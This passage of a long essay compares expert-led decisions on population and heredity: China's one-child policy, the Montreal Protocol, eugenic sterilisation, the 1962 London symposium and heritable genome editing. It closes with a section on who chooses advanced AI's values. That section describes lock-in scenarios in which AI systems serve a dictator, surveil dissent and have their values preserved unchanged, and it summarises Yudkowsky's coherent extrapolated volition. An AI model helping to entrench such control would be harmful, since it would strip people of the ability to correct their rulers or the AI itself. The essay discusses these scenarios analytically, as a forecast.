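Chinese officials have long credited the policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte calls the figure "completely bogus", because most of the fall in fertility came before 1980 and most of the rest came from economic growth. The American demographer Daniel Goodkind disagreed in 2017. He compared China with countries where fertility had fallen without such strict limits, and estimated that without its birth restrictions China would have had 360 to 520 million more people by 2015.

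Goodkind's estimate covers all the restrictions since the early 1970s and includes the children and grandchildren that people who were never born would have had. It could therefore be roughly right even if the change from two children to one made little difference. All such estimates also depend on what fertility would have been without the policy, which nobody can observe.

The policy's defenders can make a case without the 400 million figure. About twenty years earlier, a famine had killed tens of millions of people, and the large generation born after it was about to start having children. Waiting ten years for better data might have meant another 100 million people to feed. Having fewer children left families and the state with more to invest, and some urban girls got an education their parents would otherwise have kept for a brother. Greenhalgh herself grants that scientific advice helped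 by breaking a political deadlock and letting leaders adopt a strong population policy. These are good reasons for wanting lower fertility in 1980, but much weaker reasons for a one-child limit, because the earlier campaign had already halved fertility with a limit of two or three.

### The missing girls and the late reversal

Normally, about 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China the figure reached about 118 in the 2000s, as couples who wanted a son but could have only one or two children used ultrasound scans and aborted female fetuses. Some families killed newborn girls. Others did not register their daughters, so the recorded gap was larger than the real one. Son preference can skew births without a one-child limit, as it did in South Korea around 1990, but a strict limit gives parents fewer chances to have a boy without sex selection. Yicai, a business news service in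 Shanghai, reports in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) that the ratio was still 111.5 in 2025.

In 2004, a group of leading Chinese demographers petitioned the government to relax the policy. Fertility had by then been below the replacement level for about a decade. The government did not allow a second child for couples in which either parent was an only child until 2013. It announced that every couple could have two children in October 2015, about 36 years after Liang's first objections. The government also banned *Big Country with an Empty Nest*, a 2007 book by Yi Fuxian that criticised the limits, from the mainland until 2013. Hundreds of thousands of officials worked in family planning, and many local governments relied on the policy's fines.

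The government removed all penalties for larger families in 2021. According to Miao, in *China's population falls for fourth straight year*, the 7.92 million births in 2025 were the fewest since the People's Republic began in 1949. Births had reached 9.54 million in 2024, but most of that year fell in the Year of the Dragon, which is considered lucky for having children. Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026) cites official yearbook figures of 11.31 million deaths and a population of 1.405 billion, down 3.39 million in a year. People aged 65 and over now make up 15.9% of the population, nearly as many as children aged 15 and under (16.4%).

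Business Today's *China records 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025* describes a new subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three. It is too early to judge the subsidy, but Miao reports that most demographers doubt such measures can stop the decline. The one-child policy reduced the number of women who can have children now, and no later decision can change that. The policy is probably not the main cause of today's low fertility, however, since South Korea's is even lower.

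### How the Montreal Protocol works

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what caused the hole. Its first version was modest, requiring industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999.

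The treaty also set up a way to change its own targets. Three panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, report at least every four years. The World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) explains that the chairs of the science panel also bring new problems to the governments' regular meetings. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), says that hundreds of experts write and review each report. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 assessment gave authors until January to finish their second drafts, which outside reviewers read in April. The report could cite only papers that journals had accepted by June. The panel met in Geneva in July to agree on a summary for governments, and the full report is due at the end of December.

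Only governments, not the panels, can change a target. They can tighten the limits on a substance already on the treaty's list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it. To add a substance, governments have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

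As the science became clearer, governments used both methods. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and richer ones paid into a fund to help them. Manufacturers replaced many of the old gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified the 2016 amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

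The experts did not foresee everything. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of these substances would escape. Continuing emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. However, scientists found and published the problem and identified the rule that governments now need to change.

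### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The 2022 assessment, the most recent full one, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries kept to their policies. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole slightly later, in the 2070s. Recovery takes this long because the banned gases stay in the atmosphere for decades.

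The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) explains that an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, kept the air cold enough for more ozone to break down. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

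The level of those chemicals is a better measure because the weather affects it much less. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole appeared.

### Why one worked better

| | One-child policy | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer children, which many families did not want | Less of certain gases, which few people valued for themselves |
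| Measurability | Families and officials hid births, and the main effects took decades | Instruments in many countries record the gases every year |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo an abortion or replace a missing generation | Factories could have gone back to CFCs if the science had been wrong |
| Open dissent | Critics spoke in closed meetings, and the government banned a critical book | Outside scientists review the reports, and industry argued its case in public |
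| Power to bind | Officials could force individual women to comply | Governments bind themselves and can leave the treaty |

The difference in goals seems to me the most important one for the wider question. Hardly anyone cared which gas cooled their refrigerator as long as it worked and the price was similar, so experts had nearly solved the problem once they found a substitute. The one-child policy had no such solution, because nothing can substitute for a second child. Decisions about what people should be like and how many there should be will usually resemble the Chinese case in this respect.

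Good measurement helped enforce the ban on CFC-11. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012, although nobody should have been making it. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Under the one-child policy, by contrast, the officials who had to meet the birth quotas also supplied many of the figures, so they had a reason to report success.

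CFCs stay in the air for decades, so delay would have done lasting harm. Unnecessary controls would have cost money but little else, so governments could act early at little risk. China's leaders also feared that delay would do irreversible harm, but the effects of the one-child policy were irreversible too.

The experts had less formal power in China than the phrase "expert-led" suggests. Song was an adviser, like the members of the ozone panels, and Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues made the decision. But those bound by the decision had less recourse in China. A government that doubted the ozone panels could argue, vote against a proposal or refuse to ratify an amendment, whereas a woman in a Chinese village could not refuse Song's advice once the leaders had accepted it.

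This comparison doesn't prove which difference mattered, because all five favour the Montreal Protocol. Its success might be due to any one of them or any combination. There are other differences too. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them stood to profit from the replacements. I also chose these cases knowing how they had turned out, which makes it easy to find differences that seem to explain the results.

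The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also reported to governments every few years since 1990. Its reports are reviewed by outsiders and bind no one, yet carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half over that time. Open advisory panels and good measurements are therefore not enough when the remedy is expensive and nearly everyone has to change.

India's sterilisation campaign of the 1970s is a closer comparison to China's one-child policy, because it had the same goal and used methods that were just as hard to reverse. During a state of emergency, when it censored newspapers and imprisoned opponents, Indira Gandhi's government sterilised about 8 million people in a year, many under pressure. But Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost badly, partly because of the campaign, and the next government abandoned compulsion. Voters ended the worst of the campaign after about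 a year, but they could do nothing for most of the people already sterilised.

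## Choosing the traits of future people: committee, parents or both

India's government sterilised people to reduce births. Other governments had already used sterilisation to change human heredity, often on the advice of scientists. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock through breeding. By the 1920s many leading biologists, including socialists, supported it. Supporters got the laws they wanted from elected parliaments, so they did not need the rigged lots of Plato's breeding scheme.

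### Sterilisation in Virginia and Sweden

A 1924 Virginia law let officials sterilise inmates of state institutions whom they judged to have hereditary insanity or "imbecility". They chose 18-year-old Carrie Buck to test the law in court. According to the DNA Learning Center's *Buck vs. Bell Supreme Court Decision (3)*, the institution also considered her mother and daughter feeble-minded, although the daughter was still a baby. Harry Laughlin, a prominent eugenicist, gave an expert opinion on the family without meeting them.

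In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Holmes (1927) argued for the majority that a state which can ask its best citizens to die in war can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". Buck's daughter later made her school's honour roll, and died at eight.

American states went on to sterilise almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California, according to Teaching American History's edition of Holmes's opinion. North Carolina did not stop until 1977. Sweden's programme ran from 1934 to 1976. Euronews' *How did Sweden sterilise up to 30,000 people against their will* (2023) puts the number of forced sterilisations at 20,000 to 33,000. The European Disability Forum's *Sweden's legislation on forced sterilisation* cites an official inquiry's total of about 63,000, mostly women. The totals differ mainly because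 many of the women had formally consented, and historians disagree about how many had a real choice.

Both countries were democracies, so this record also counts against elected governments. Voters could have removed the politicians responsible, as Indians did in 1977, but the victims were few, mostly poor and easy to ignore. Sweden's government set up its inquiry only after the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about the programme in 1997. According to the Eugenics Archive, almost 1,600 people received 175,000 crowns each between 1999 and 2002. They were at most 8% of the people the state had forced to be sterilised, many of whom had died by then.

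The policy was also bad genetics. Suppose that a child has a certain disease only if it inherits a faulty gene from both parents, and that one person in 10,000 has the disease. One copy of the gene in 100 is then faulty, and about 198 people in 10,000 are healthy carriers. Sterilising everyone with the disease would remove only 1% of the faulty copies, because carriers have the rest. If q is the share of copies that are faulty at the start, the share after n generations is

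q ÷ (1 + nq).

With q at 0.01, halving the share of faulty copies takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. Selection works much faster against a disease that needs only one faulty copy, such as Huntington's. But "feeble-mindedness" was a label that officials gave people for many reasons, including poverty and having a child outside marriage, rather than a single disease of either type.

### The London symposium of 1962

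Nazi Germany's crimes discredited compulsory eugenics, but many scientists still hoped to improve human heredity by other means. In 1962 the Ciba Foundation invited 27 contributors, several of them Nobel laureates, to London to discuss humanity's biological future. *Man and His Future* (1963) contains their papers and arguments.

The geneticist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, estimated that about 20% of people are born with a new harmful mutation. To keep such mutations from accumulating, he argued, a similar share of each generation would have to die young or have no children, but modern medicine keeps nearly everyone alive. In a speech that Time's *Frozen Fatherhood* reported, he said that treating every human life as equally sacred was ultimately incompatible with human survival.

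Muller's remedy was voluntary. Banks would freeze the sperm of outstanding men, preferably for at least twenty years, so that people could judge the donors' lives with less bias. Couples would read the donors' records, consult specialists and make the final choice themselves. Muller rejected eugenics by dictatorship because he expected a dictator to breed a servile population. He expected free choices to go well because nearly all peoples admire wisdom, kindness, creativity and health.

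Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, was less committed to free choice. He asked whether people have a right to have children at all, and imagined a government putting a sterilising chemical in food and giving the antidote only to people with a licence. He later called this proposal playful, but also said society basically has the right to decide. The physician Alex Comfort replied that whatever rights people have to produce children, nobody else has the right to stop them.

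The printed discussion shows more dissent than Cobb (2025) describes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, which says that virtually everyone at the meeting advocated some form of eugenics. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski asked what problem Muller was trying to solve, since he knew of no evidence that humanity was deteriorating. He pointed out that Scottish children's intelligence test scores had risen over the previous 25 years. The biologist Julian Huxley replied, fairly, that those children were just growing up faster, but he admitted that the evidence for genetic decline was "mainly deductive".

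Marc Klein, a French biologist who had survived Auschwitz, warned that German schools under Hitler had taught a "directed" biology and that a professor had written a long biological introduction to the 1933 sterilisation law. Huxley answered that the biological profession should take charge of teaching. His answer misses Klein's point, because professional scientists had helped to produce the directed biology.

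The participants also doubted that anyone could choose the goals. Klein recalled that Muller had once asked what woman would not be proud to bear a child of Lenin or Darwin, and doubted that Muller would still group the two together. Huxley thought Muller had changed his mind in the right direction. But if the world had followed Muller's first list, children would already have been born on the basis of it by the time he revised it.

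Donald MacKay, who studied how brains process information, also objected that if a committee chose the traits of the next generation, people with those traits would form the next committee and choose the traits of their own successors. He compared this to steering by "a landmark tied to your own ship's head". If each committee wanted people to be 5% more cautious than its own members, then after eight generations, or about two centuries, people would be 48% more cautious than the first committee.

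The biologist Peter Medawar concluded from the arguments among the participants that human beings could not be trusted to set long-term eugenic goals. This is good evidence about expert committees, because a more distinguished group would have been hard to find. But it isn't decisive, because nobody had asked the participants to agree, and a committee that had to decide might have reached a compromise.

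Another participant, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, described a dilemma that later writers have not fully resolved. He thought the social control needed to make eugenics effective would be offensive and dangerous. He considered individual choice socially ideal but thought it would not work, because people would choose celebrities who resembled exaggerated versions of themselves. In 1980 the businessman Robert Graham opened a sperm bank in California based on Muller's idea. William Shockley, a physicist by then better known for his claims about race and intelligence, was the only Nobel laureate who publicly admitted donating. The bank closed in 1999 after producing about 200 children, far too few to affect the population.

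### What is wrong with playing God

In *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1984) asks who should choose the traits of future people. He assumes that genetic engineering will one day work and accepts its use against disease. He also asks whether people should use it to improve those who are healthy, for example by raising average intelligence.

Many people object that choosing the traits of future people would be playing God. Glover finds the objection clear only if God exists and has a plan that genetic engineers would disrupt. Even then, it would be hard to know why medicine does not disrupt the plan too. Without such a plan, the objection might mean that people should never interfere with natural selection, but that would rule out medicine. If it means only that people should never alter genes, it would rule out curing Huntington's disease in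 an embryo. The objection also does not depend on the present level of intelligence being ideal, since nobody would want to lower it if it were naturally higher.

Glover thinks a better objection is that any group choosing the traits of future people would have a limited outlook, and its limits might become the boundaries of human variety. The present genetic lottery produces an enormous range of people, including many whom no planner would have thought of. Judging by what scientists have written on the subject, he expects that they would overrate intelligence if they made the choice. The London discussion supports him. Huxley calculated that raising the average IQ by 1.5 points would produce nearly 50% more people with an IQ of at least 160, while Comfort complained that his colleagues kept confusing intelligence with a well-adjusted personality.

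Glover doubts that doctors, politicians or civil servants would do better. He also considers a committee of businessmen, trade unionists, academics, lawyers and a clergyman. It would notice more than a committee of scientists, but it would still set one policy for everyone. Its members might all take the same valuable traits for granted, such as a sense of humour or emotional warmth, and so fail to protect them. Glover thinks accidentally producing emotionally cold people is one of the worst results imaginable.

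The committee could aim for variety, or leave most traits to chance and change only a few, which would reduce the danger considerably. But it could not deliberately preserve kinds of variety it had not thought of, and it might not know that changing one trait would affect another.

Correcting a mistake could also be difficult. Glover imagines a programme that aims for creative people and produces people who are creative but violent. These people may say that they like themselves as they are, and violently refuse to let the planners alter their children. He concludes that extreme caution is necessary, but not a complete ban, because some benefits might be large enough to justify a very small risk.

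### Lewis on power over later generations

The writer C. S. Lewis had made a more sweeping objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. Contraception, for example, gives people living now power over whether later people exist. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be weaker than that one. However good their machines were, the earlier generation would already have decided how they would use them.

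Lewis thought that the planners, whom he called Conditioners, would have no good basis for their choices. They would be deciding what later people should value, so they could not treat any existing value as binding. They would be left to follow whichever of their own impulses was strongest.

Parents and teachers already shape children who have not consented. Glover points out that schools do far more than prevent defects, since they encourage children to be generous, imaginative and curious. He asks why the same aims should be forbidden when the means are genetic. One answer comes from Lewis, who compared traditional teachers to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new planners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. The values a traditional teacher passes on also apply to the teacher, so a pupil who has learned to value honesty can criticize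 the teacher for lying.

This difference is real, but schooling and genetic changes can each fall on either side of it. A government can use schools to produce obedient soldiers, treating pupils as the poultry-keeper treats his birds. Parents who gave a child genetic resistance to malaria would give the child more choices without deciding how the child should live. Lewis's argument is therefore much stronger against designing people's values and temperaments than against improving their health or memory.

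Education is also easier to reject than an inherited temperament. The biologist Gregory Pincus reminded the London meeting that adolescents almost automatically reject many of their parents' teachings. A child cannot rebel against an inherited temperament in the same way, partly because that temperament would influence whether the child wanted to rebel. People already inherit temperaments they did not choose, but nobody picked those temperaments to suit a plan.

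Lewis's claim about impulses is less convincing. Planners might keep the values they grew up with, as Muller did when he listed wisdom and kindness. MacKay's argument does not depend on planners losing their values, because sincere planners could still move a little further in each generation from what the first ones wanted.

### The genetic supermarket

The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought nobody needed to choose a plan for everyone. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which biologists would supply the traits that prospective parents asked for, "within certain moral limits". *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (Gyngell and Douglas, 2014) traces liberal eugenics to this proposal. Supporters of liberal eugenics treat parents' free choice as the default and require a justification for any restriction.

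In a genetic supermarket, millions of couples would each choose their own children's traits. This addresses Glover's worry about a single group's outlook, and it also avoids compulsion. In *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*, Singer sees no comparison between a couple who choose prenatal testing and a state that sterilises people by force.

Glover agrees that the supermarket would in many ways be better than a central body, but he doubts that it could run without one, because some parents might choose traits that harm their children. He imagines members of an extreme sect who want a child unable to read, so that books cannot corrupt its faith. Laws already protect children from cruelty and require parents to educate them, and it would be strange to protect a child from its parents after birth but not from a genetic choice that did the same harm.

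Parents' choices could also unbalance the numbers of boys and girls. Nozick suggested that parents could follow reports of recent births and choose the scarcer sex, or that a charity could pay bonuses to restore the balance. Glover was not reassured, because the people with most reason to pay would be young people who could not find partners, and they would have little money while growing up. Sex-selective abortion in China and South Korea later showed that his concern was realistic.

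Fashion is another problem, because a supermarket reduces variety if most customers want the same thing. Glover also worries about traits that help a child only by putting others at a disadvantage. If enough parents chose to make their children competitive and selfish, parents who disliked those traits might feel forced to choose them too.

Height is a simpler example. Gyngell and Douglas cite evidence that tall people earn more and are more likely to have long-term partners, but these advantages come from being taller than other people. Suppose parents can add 10 centimetres to a child's height. A child 10 centimetres taller than everyone else gains 10 points of well-being, and one 10 centimetres shorter loses 10. The treatment costs each family the equivalent of 2 points. If nearly everyone is taller, each child also loses 3 points because people need more food and bigger buildings and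 vehicles.

| | Other parents do nothing | Other parents add 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| You do nothing | 0 | −13 |
| You add 10 cm | +8 | −5 |

A child is 8 points better off if its parents add the height, whatever other parents do. If all parents reason this way, every child ends up at −5, instead of the 0 they would have had if nobody had used the treatment. A tax worth more than 8 points would solve the problem, and to introduce it officials would need to know only that competing for height leaves everyone worse off, not what the ideal human height is.

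The figures are invented, and Gyngell and Douglas think the real problem might be limited. Height by itself does not seem to make women happier, and very tall people have more heart trouble and can find it hard to attract partners, so the race for height would probably stop eventually. They also take the risk to a population's immunity seriously. For example, a gene variant that protects against malaria makes people more vulnerable to HIV. If HIV were slightly more common, every couple might sensibly choose the other variant, and a malaria epidemic could then make a large part of the population ill at once.

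They also suggest that parents who want happy children might select against introversion and a tendency to depression, and so reduce the variety of thinking that helps groups solve problems. This example is weaker because the evidence that people prone to depression have better analytical skills is disputed, and it would be hard to tell parents that their child should suffer from depression because it might help a group solve problems.

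### Glover's mixed system

Glover prefers a mixed system in which parents choose and the public sets limits through politics. He expects much argument about those limits and says that elections in the twenty-first century may be about deeper matters than economics. A central body would mostly veto choices that were plainly harmful or that left everyone worse off. This is a more realistic job than designing people, and it remains possible even if value pluralism is true and there is no single best kind of person.

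People can still find it hard to agree on what counts as harm. Singer describes Deaf parents who refuse hearing implants for their children because they value Deaf culture and its language. He proposes that if inflicting a condition on a newborn would be child abuse, then preventing it must at least be permissible, other things being equal. The principle is plausible, but it covers only what parents may do, not whether a government may stop Deaf parents from choosing a deaf child. Britain has done so since 2009 by forbidding clinics to prefer an embryo with a serious abnormality over one without it.

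Glover might accept one exception to his mixed system, if a central decision were the only way to avoid a great catastrophe or secure a huge benefit. Ruling this out completely would be unreasonable. If a new disease threatened to kill everyone without a certain gene, for example, few people would insist on leaving the choice to parents.

However, the exception gives planners a reason to announce catastrophes. Muller sincerely thought genetic decline was one, and Song Jian thought the same of China's population growth. Glover's condition that a central decision be the only remedy is therefore important. Under it, Muller's critics could have refused compulsion either by disputing the decline or by pointing out that there would be generations in which to try something milder.

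### From the 2015 summit to the first edited children

Glover's question became practical after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In heritable genome editing, scientists edit an early embryo, and the resulting person can pass the change on to later generations. Editing a patient's blood cells normally affects only that patient.

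In December 2015, the scientific academies of the United States and China and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in patients until researchers had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not say how to recognise such a consensus, or whether it had to exist in one country or in all of them.

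Just over a year later, a committee of the American academies was more permissive, saying that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. It called for continuing public participation but did not require a consensus first.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, because a natural variant that disables it protects people against most forms of HIV. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash his sperm to prevent him from passing it on. The edits did not exactly match the natural variant, and one twin still had a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

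Gyngell and Douglas had used CCR5 as an example four years before the announcement. They warned that parents might choose the protective form even where HIV was rare, and that this form could leave people more vulnerable to infections that had not yet evolved. A review by competent outsiders would probably have stopped He, since he was taking unknown risks with healthy embryos to prevent an infection that doctors could prevent more safely. His case therefore strongly supports giving a committee a veto, but it provides little evidence about whether a committee should choose people's traits.

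### What the committees decided and what they left open

After the twins' birth, the American academies and the Royal Society set up an international commission, which reported in September 2020. Its members concluded that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough to attempt a pregnancy. They also said that if a country ever allowed embryo editing, the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child related to both of them. Such couples are rare, because most couples at risk of passing on one of these diseases can have several embryos tested and choose one without it.

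In 2019, a World Health Organization committee said that clinical use of human germline editing would be irresponsible at that time. In July 2021, it published recommendations that focused on oversight. It proposed an international register of research, a way to report unethical or unsafe work, and measures against clinics that move to countries with weak rules.

| Group | What its members decided | What they left to others |
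|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit organisers | Clinical use would be irresponsible for now | Whether a use is appropriate, through a broad consensus |
| 2020 commission | The technique was not ready, and which uses should come first | Whether to allow it, through public debate in each country |
| WHO committee, 2021 | How governments could oversee research and share information | Which uses, if any, a country should permit |

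These groups were much more modest than Muller or Crick, since none of them claimed to know what future people should be like. But their technical conclusions included some moral judgements. No test can show that editing is perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much risk to a child is acceptable. Someone also has to decide which diseases are serious, and Glover had already pointed out that the boundary between illness and normal variation can be blurred. His example was an enzyme that affects mood. If doctors may raise an abnormally low level of it, it is not obvious why they may not also raise one at the bottom of the normal range.

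The commission also influenced the public debate over whether to allow heritable editing, although the academies had asked it only to describe a responsible route to clinical use. Leaving that decision to others was sensible, but a detailed plan for clinical use can make it seem more likely. Critics of the 2017 report had similarly complained that it moved from whether to allow heritable editing to how to allow it.

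Consensus is also an imperfect test of whether a decision is wise, and is better seen as a source of legitimacy. Many people opposed in vitro fertilisation before the first such birth in 1978, and most came to accept it once they saw healthy children. If doctors had needed a broad consensus first, millions of people might not have been born. Public agreement can also be wrong, as when American and Swedish voters tolerated compulsory sterilisation.

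Few governments have tried to find out what an informed public thinks. In 2022 a British citizens' jury of 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions spent several days questioning experts. A large majority wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. The jurors' experience made them well informed about such diseases, but also unrepresentative of the whole public.

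A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering trials. The organisers of a third international summit, in London in 2023, said heritable editing was still unacceptable.

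Companies have become more interested all the same. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research on editing embryos to prevent disease, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. The same year, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

Several American companies already offer a limited version of Nozick's supermarket without gene editing. They estimate the traits of a couple's embryos, in some cases including height and intelligence, so that the couple can choose among them. A 2019 study calculated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 centimetres of height, or 2.5 IQ points, on average. The gain is small because known genes predict these traits poorly and because the embryos all come from the same two parents, a limit that editing could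 eventually remove.

The 2020 commission left the decision about editing to each country. But a company needs permission from only one country, and the people it edits can have children anywhere. Protecting a few children from a rare disease would barely change humanity's genes, but if millions of parents bought the same trait, the change could be large, and other countries would have had no say in it. In that case national limits would be too weak, but a world body strong enough to enforce a single limit would have much of the power that Glover did not want any group to have.

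## Who chooses the values of advanced AI

A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) might acquire that kind of power without a government granting it. Its staff train a system to prefer some actions to others, and every copy tends to behave the same way wherever people use it. If such systems came to do most of the world's research, office work and policing, whoever had chosen their values could shape human development more than any of the scientists who met in London in 1962 hoped to.

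Nobody knows whether AI will become that capable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that could replace human researchers would likely produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Elections, courts and conversation would not speed up as much. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the last century had run ten times as fast. A society changing at that pace would have little time to notice that it had given its AI the wrong values.

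### How values could become permanent

Past rulers never quite managed to entrench their values or their rule permanently, which is called lock-in, because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and their soldiers sometimes changed sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways advanced AI could remove these obstacles.

A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If machines did their work and obeyed only him, he would need almost no one's consent. AI systems could also search everyone's messages and movements for signs of dissent, and perhaps detect lies. He could store a copy of a perfectly loyal system and regularly restore the working copies from it, so that their values never drifted as those of human officials do.

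Values could also become permanent without a dictator. Two countries might have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. Parents with strong religious beliefs might use new technology to make their children unable to give up those beliefs. A world government, once established, would have no rival states.

These mechanisms would change the odds of a good succession. With ordinary rulers, some handover is likely to go wrong within two centuries, so a policy is unlikely to last that long, whether it is wise or foolish. A ruler who could copy his values exactly into machines would have no such handovers. His values would be much easier to preserve but much harder to correct. Even good values might then serve people badly, like the instructions of Plato's physician, who has gone abroad and cannot see that the patient's condition has changed.

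All this is a forecast. Some of the same tools would also be useful. Surveillance could catch someone engineering a plague, and an unbreakable treaty could prevent a war. Developers cannot yet reliably give a system the values they intend, so a would-be dictator might lock in values he did not choose.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looked for a way for the builders of a superintelligent machine to avoid deciding what everyone else should value. He thought that programmers who wrote their favourite moral principles into such a machine would make their own mistakes permanent. He wanted the machine instead to predict what humanity would want under better conditions, and to act where those wishes agreed.

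Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred who hated less would be horrified by the plan, so the machine would not count killing Steve among his wishes. The last condition is included because people learn kindness and good arguments from one another and would not learn them alone.

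Some of these predictions would be much less trustworthy than others. Yudkowsky describes the reasons with three terms that he admits are makeshift. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the hypothetical treatment that lets people live to 150.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The machine cannot predict what the improved person would want | A wiser Fred might accept the treatment or refuse it, depending on chance events |
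| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict each other | Fred would resent a long life if he had one and a short life if he did not |
| Distance | The improved wish is hard to explain to the person as he is now | Fred would see why he should refuse only after decades of study |

The machine would act where many people's improved wishes agreed strongly and clearly. Because strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%.

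Yudkowsky also sets a higher bar for making people do something than for stopping them. If there were an 80% chance that our distant, wiser selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. Spread and distance should therefore weaken the case for requiring an action much faster than the case for forbidding one. Brennan's expert veto and Glover's mixed system divide responsibilities in a similar way.

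He partly withdrew this rule in the same essay because, if every large change needed near-unanimous support, people might never replace the programmers' first version with a better one. He decided that humanity might adopt the rule later, but that the machine should not necessarily start with it. A high bar for action protects people from a mistaken machine, but it can also prevent them from correcting mistakes in the machine's starting point.

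### Why not ask the wisest people?

Under this scheme, the programmers' wishes count for no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky defends this by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building the machine and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They would not follow advice to use American values, any more than he would follow advice to use theirs. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, work out what it would think if it knew more, and include the rest of the world in case its own errors were too deep to correct this way. He concludes that he should follow that advice himself.

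The argument works only between people who fear being wrong, because someone who is sure of his values and sure of finishing first doesn't need such a bargain.

Yudkowsky also considers giving the decision to the wisest and kindest people. Somebody would have to define wisdom and kindness, and programmers who built their own definition into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy. Even the best people might not be good enough, and the machine would then have to improve on their judgement. He asks why, in that case, it should not improve on everyone's judgement in the same way.

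This argument is strong against a committee that claims its present judgement is final, but weaker against one that only provides the starting point, because learning and reflection may not remove every difference in values. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish however far the machine extrapolated their values. They might then vote to let anyone with a powerful enough computer create and torture conscious beings. A machine that had started from the values of the kinder 20% would not have allowed this.

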